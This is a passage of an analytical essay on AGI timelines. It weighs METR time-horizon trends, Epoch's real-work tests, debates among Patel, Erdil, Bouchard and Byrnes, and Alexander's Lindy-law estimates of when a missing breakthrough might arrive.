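METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the horizon kept doubling at that pace, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in autumn 2028.

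The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timings of human workers are systematically off. An error that large would change the 27-hour estimate to 12 or 62 hours, but it would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

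A bigger problem is that the tasks may not resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about 18 months, but Naam found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

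Forecasters have also overreacted to single measurements. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had scored about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), even though the score's uncertainty ranged from 5 to 66 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

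Mathematics has moved even faster. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In autumn 2026, a model solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems each with a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the Millennium problem without that ability.

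Models do much worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The standard is high, since two Claude models fell short of it despite matching a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the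 models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

These results support the narrower premise that LLMs lack reliable judgement on work that nobody can score automatically. Reinforcement learning, which drove the gains in coding and mathematics, is hard to apply without a score. Closing that gap may require a new learning method, or laboratories may be able to close it by paying experts to grade enough examples. The argument for long timelines depends on a new method being necessary, which neither METR's results nor Epoch's show.

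Researchers who agree that something is missing differ on how deep the problem goes. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in late 2025, Sutskever called the models' poor generalisation "a very fundamental thing". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought AGI was a decade away but considered the remaining problems "tractable".

### Why Patel shortened his forecast and Erdil is more cautious

For much of 2025, Patel argued that the lack of continual learning kept AGI distant. He said in November 2026 that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

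In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel has not concluded that current AI has everything it needs. He says that it is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium problem but can't edit his videos. He argues that AI research is closer to mathematics than to video editing, because researchers can measure whether a change helped. During pretraining, for example, they check how well the model predicts text it has not seen. LLMs could therefore find the missing ingredient before they have it themselves.

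Patel also thinks that solving well-defined problems is more valuable in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, whereas a laboratory will use a training recipe that nobody understands. One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that choosing a measure that a model can't game is most of the work of building AGI. Patel answers that good learning methods tend to help everywhere, as the transformer did though it was designed for translation. His reply addresses the worry that measures are too narrow better than the worry that models will game them.

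Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median date of 2040 for full automation. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he put the chance of a "software-only singularity" within three years at 10–20%. By this he means a feedback loop in which AI improves AI many times over without extra chips or much new data. He thinks the evidence is too weak to justify a higher estimate. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear once AI has automated AI research.

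Erdil's forecast has shortened too. An earlier interview with Patel, given while he and Tamay Besiroglu were launching the company Mechanize, has a section headed "AGI will take another 3 decades". The two dates are only roughly comparable, because AGI and full automation may not be the same thing.

Patel and Erdil agree that today's systems fall well short of human experts. They disagree mainly about whether AI can find what is missing without much more computation.

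### No candidate works at scale

The premise about candidates is the safest of the three, since none of the eight families, taken whole, works at scale.

The argument supports long timelines less than it seems to, because an ingredient can enter mainstream systems without its original research programme winning. Joint embedding did so in computer vision, as did neurosymbolic methods through code tools and proof checkers. Outsiders also can't see everything the laboratories have. METR (2026) disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

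New architectures and learning rules may also matter less than the premise suggests. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mostly through better filtering and better synthetic text. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer accounts for most algorithmic gains since 2012, but the two findings are compatible because the transformer was already two years old when Patel and Han's comparison begins. If recent progress has come mainly from data, the failure of eight alternative approaches is a poor guide to how soon AGI will arrive.

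### Bouchard and Byrnes on when to start the clock

The premise that ideas mature slowly has the most obvious historical support, including the 18-year average lag in Wissner-Gross's list of six breakthroughs. Yarrow Bouchard and Steven Byrnes debated it online in late 2025. Neither expected LLMs to become AGI, so they disagreed about how fast whatever comes next could develop.

Bouchard argued that the chance of AGI by 2032 was well below 0.1%. Even if someone discovered the right approach soon, Bouchard thought it extremely unlikely that it could be developed into a working AGI within seven years.

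Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered with the example of LLMs, which went from early experiments in 2018 to the systems of 2025. Problems that had seemed hopeless at the start were routine by the end. Byrnes did not claim that this proved anything about the next approach, but thought it justified starting from roughly even odds.

Bouchard replied that the answer depends on the example. Forty-one years passed between the invention of backpropagation in 1970 and AlexNet, which Bouchard dated to 2011, although it won the ImageNet competition in 2012. It took 73 years to get from the first mathematical model of a neural network, in 1943, to AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016.

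Bouchard also cited two researchers who have their own plans for reaching AGI:

- **LeCun** said in 2024 that carrying out his plan would take "at least a decade and probably much more". Counting from his 2022 paper on autonomous machine intelligence, that means at least 12 years.
- **Sutton** said in 2024 that there was a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030, eight years after he co-wrote his own plan, the Alberta Plan. It is unclear whether he meant building AGI or only knowing how to.

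Bouchard regards even these estimates as goals, not forecasts. LeCun has told people to distrust anyone who promises AGI in ten years, himself included. Sutton said that researchers should aim for 2030 knowing that they would probably fail.

An approach usually spends years or decades in obscure papers, and Byrnes agreed that getting from the first of these to superhuman AI takes much longer than seven years. Byrnes disagreed about the time from the last obscure paper, after which the results are too impressive for other researchers to ignore, and guessed that AGI might follow only zero to two years later.

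How long deep learning took to succeed depends on the starting point. It won the ImageNet competition 42 years after Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis, but only two years after backpropagation on a graphics processor set a record on MNIST in 2010. Byrnes's figure of seven years for LLMs likewise starts after the invention of the transformer, and counting from 1970 would give 55.

Bouchard's count measures an idea's whole life, while Byrnes's measures how much warning people get. Forecasting AGI requires knowing how much work remains, and nobody can identify the last obscure paper until afterwards. Bouchard accepted that no rigorous estimate was possible and described the original claim as an intuition. Byrnes would not have objected to a figure below 20%, so the two were closer than their opening statements suggest.

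Bouchard also argued that researchers with unusual ideas can't get funding. This has become less true for famous researchers, as AMI Labs has since raised $1.03 billion to pursue LeCun's approach. An unknown researcher with the right paper could still struggle to raise money.

### Alexander's calculation

In May 2026 Scott Alexander tried to estimate how long a new approach would take to appear. His essay in Astral Codex Ten grants, for the sake of argument, that LLMs will never become AGI. It then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for t years will probably last about as long again. This formula gives his figures:

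chance of waiting more than s further years = t / (t + s)

The transformer is nine years old, so t is 9. The median wait is nine years, the value of s that makes the formula equal one half. The chance of a breakthrough within three years is 1 − 9/(9 + 3) = 25%. The table applies the formula to four landmarks on Alexander's list of steps that led to modern LLMs. He worked out the 25% and 50% figures for the transformer and deep learning.

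| AGI needs a breakthrough as big as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| The multi-layer network (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

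LeCun wants to keep deep learning but replace LLMs, which corresponds to the transformer row. Marcus's proposal to combine deep learning with something else is harder to place. Alexander concludes that even sceptics like these should see a 25% chance of the necessary breakthrough within three to five years, about as soon as many LLM enthusiasts expect AGI.

The formula also allows for long waits. In the transformer row, it gives a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27 years and a one-in-ten chance of waiting more than 81. Someone arguing for long timelines could cite those figures with equal justification.

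The formula treats the present as a random moment between the last breakthrough and the next, and uses no other information. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer network, it would have given the same median wait of nine years. The next landmark on Alexander's list came 34 years later. The formula would have given a 21% chance of a wait that long, so this example doesn't refute it, but it shows that the actual wait can be much longer than the median.

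Alexander himself raises the objection that easy discoveries come first and later ones take longer. He replies that fields attract more researchers as they grow, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant, and that AI has grown exceptionally fast. He therefore expects the actual wait to be shorter than the formula predicts.

The formula estimates the wait for an advance as important as the transformer, but he does not consider whether that advance would supply what AGI lacks. If only half of such advances would, the 25% chance that the next one arrives within three years becomes a 12.5% chance that it arrives in that time and supplies what is missing. Hassabis's "one or two more breakthroughs" also means that a second might be needed.

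### Would existing computers remove the lag?

The formula covers the wait for someone to invent the new approach. The argument for long timelines also includes the lag between invention and success, which Alexander thinks will be short. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, and he says most of that time went into building bigger computers and models. Those computers now exist, so a lab could quickly train a new kind of model at full size.

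How much this matters can be seen by adding different lags to his figures for the transformer:

| Lag after invention | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2029 | 2035 |
| 5 years, as from the transformer to ChatGPT | 2034 | 2040 |
| 18 years, the average of Wissner-Gross's six cases | 2047 | 2053 |

Alexander is probably right that some of the lag has gone, since the first GPT model came only a year after the transformer. But in the five years before ChatGPT, researchers also developed training on human feedback, which he lists as a separate landmark and which bigger computers would not have produced.

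Existing computers help an idea only if a lack of computation was holding it back, as may be true of continual learning and joint embedding for video. Capsule networks had a different problem. Laboratories with plenty of graphics processors could have scaled them up at any time since they appeared, in the same year as the transformer, but the hierarchy of parts and wholes did not form even in small networks. Spiking networks and analog versions of predictive coding would need different chips.

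A laboratory must also be willing to test the idea. Alexander thinks laboratories will turn to other proposals only when LLMs stop improving. If he is right, the computers exist but are in use, and serious testing of a new idea may not begin until then. He expects that testing to take a few months, which is optimistic for ideas like predictive coding, whose supporters have spent years adjusting initial values and step sizes to get ten layers to train on ImageNet.

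### Could AI search the old ideas faster?

Past lags come from a period when only people did research. If AI can now test ideas much faster, future lags may be shorter.

How quickly a laboratory can test old ideas depends largely on how well AI chooses which experiments to run. If a model needed only half as much experimental computation as a human expert to reach the same result, the laboratory could test twice as many ideas on the same chips.

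In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. It also measured a narrower task, since speeding up an existing script doesn't require finding a new idea.

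In the largest claim, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic commissioned the work and redacted the most useful evidence shortly before its stock-market launch. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. In a separate assessment, METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

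Faster research would shorten only part of the lag. If half of an 18-year lag is research and half is waiting for better chips or data, doubling the speed of research would cut the total to 13.5 years, and even infinitely fast research would leave nine. Erdil is cautious for a similar reason. He doubts that better algorithms can keep compensating for a fixed supply of chips.

Epoch found that models tend to reuse existing ideas. This tendency is a serious weakness if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, but it is close to the skill required if the missing ingredient is already in an old paper. Patel reports that Sholto Douglas thinks researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because attention was already known. A large team of AI agents could do well at trying many combinations of known ideas, although a two-year speedup is small compared with most of the lags in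 the historical record.

Agents' habit of relying on first attempts is a bigger problem, since dormant ideas often look bad until someone tunes them carefully. Searching also works best when a test gives a clear result. An agent could train predictive coding networks at ten sizes and measure their errors. Checking whether a continual learning method lets a system master a job over six months would be harder, because each trial would take six months.

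### Why the same history gives opposite answers

The lags that people cite for long timelines also produce short ones, depending on the starting date. All the dates below come from figures already given.

| Assumption about the missing ingredient | Calculation | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has published it, and it takes as long as backpropagation took by Bouchard's count | 2026 + 41 | 2067 |
| Nobody has published it, and it takes the average time of Wissner-Gross's six cases | 2026 + 18 | 2044 |
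| Nobody has published it, and it arrives at Alexander's median and works at once | 2026 + 9 | 2035 |
| It is LeCun's design, and his minimum from 2024 is right | 2024 + 10 | 2034 or later |
| Its last obscure paper appears now, and it then develops as fast as LLMs did | 2026 + 7 | 2033 |
| It is continual learning, dated from 1989, and it takes as long as backpropagation took | 1989 + 41 | 2030 |

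Each row assumes that the idea will succeed, and many ideas never do, so none of these is a forecast. The first and last rows use the same 41-year lag but differ by 37 years. A long lag implies a long wait only for a new idea, and seven of the eight families are already more than 25 years old.

Whether timelines are long or short therefore depends on how much of the work on the missing ingredient is already done. If a published idea needs only more computation, data and tuning, AGI could be close even though the idea took decades to develop. If nobody has found the central idea yet, the old lags are more relevant, unless AI research has made them obsolete. People who expect long timelines usually assume that the work has barely begun, while their opponents assume that it is nearly finished.

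A scaling test would provide some evidence about any particular idea. If the gap between the idea and the mainstream method narrowed as networks grew, that would suggest that most of the difficult work is over. Continual learning, which both Hassabis and Sutton name as missing, has not yet had such a test at the size of an LLM.
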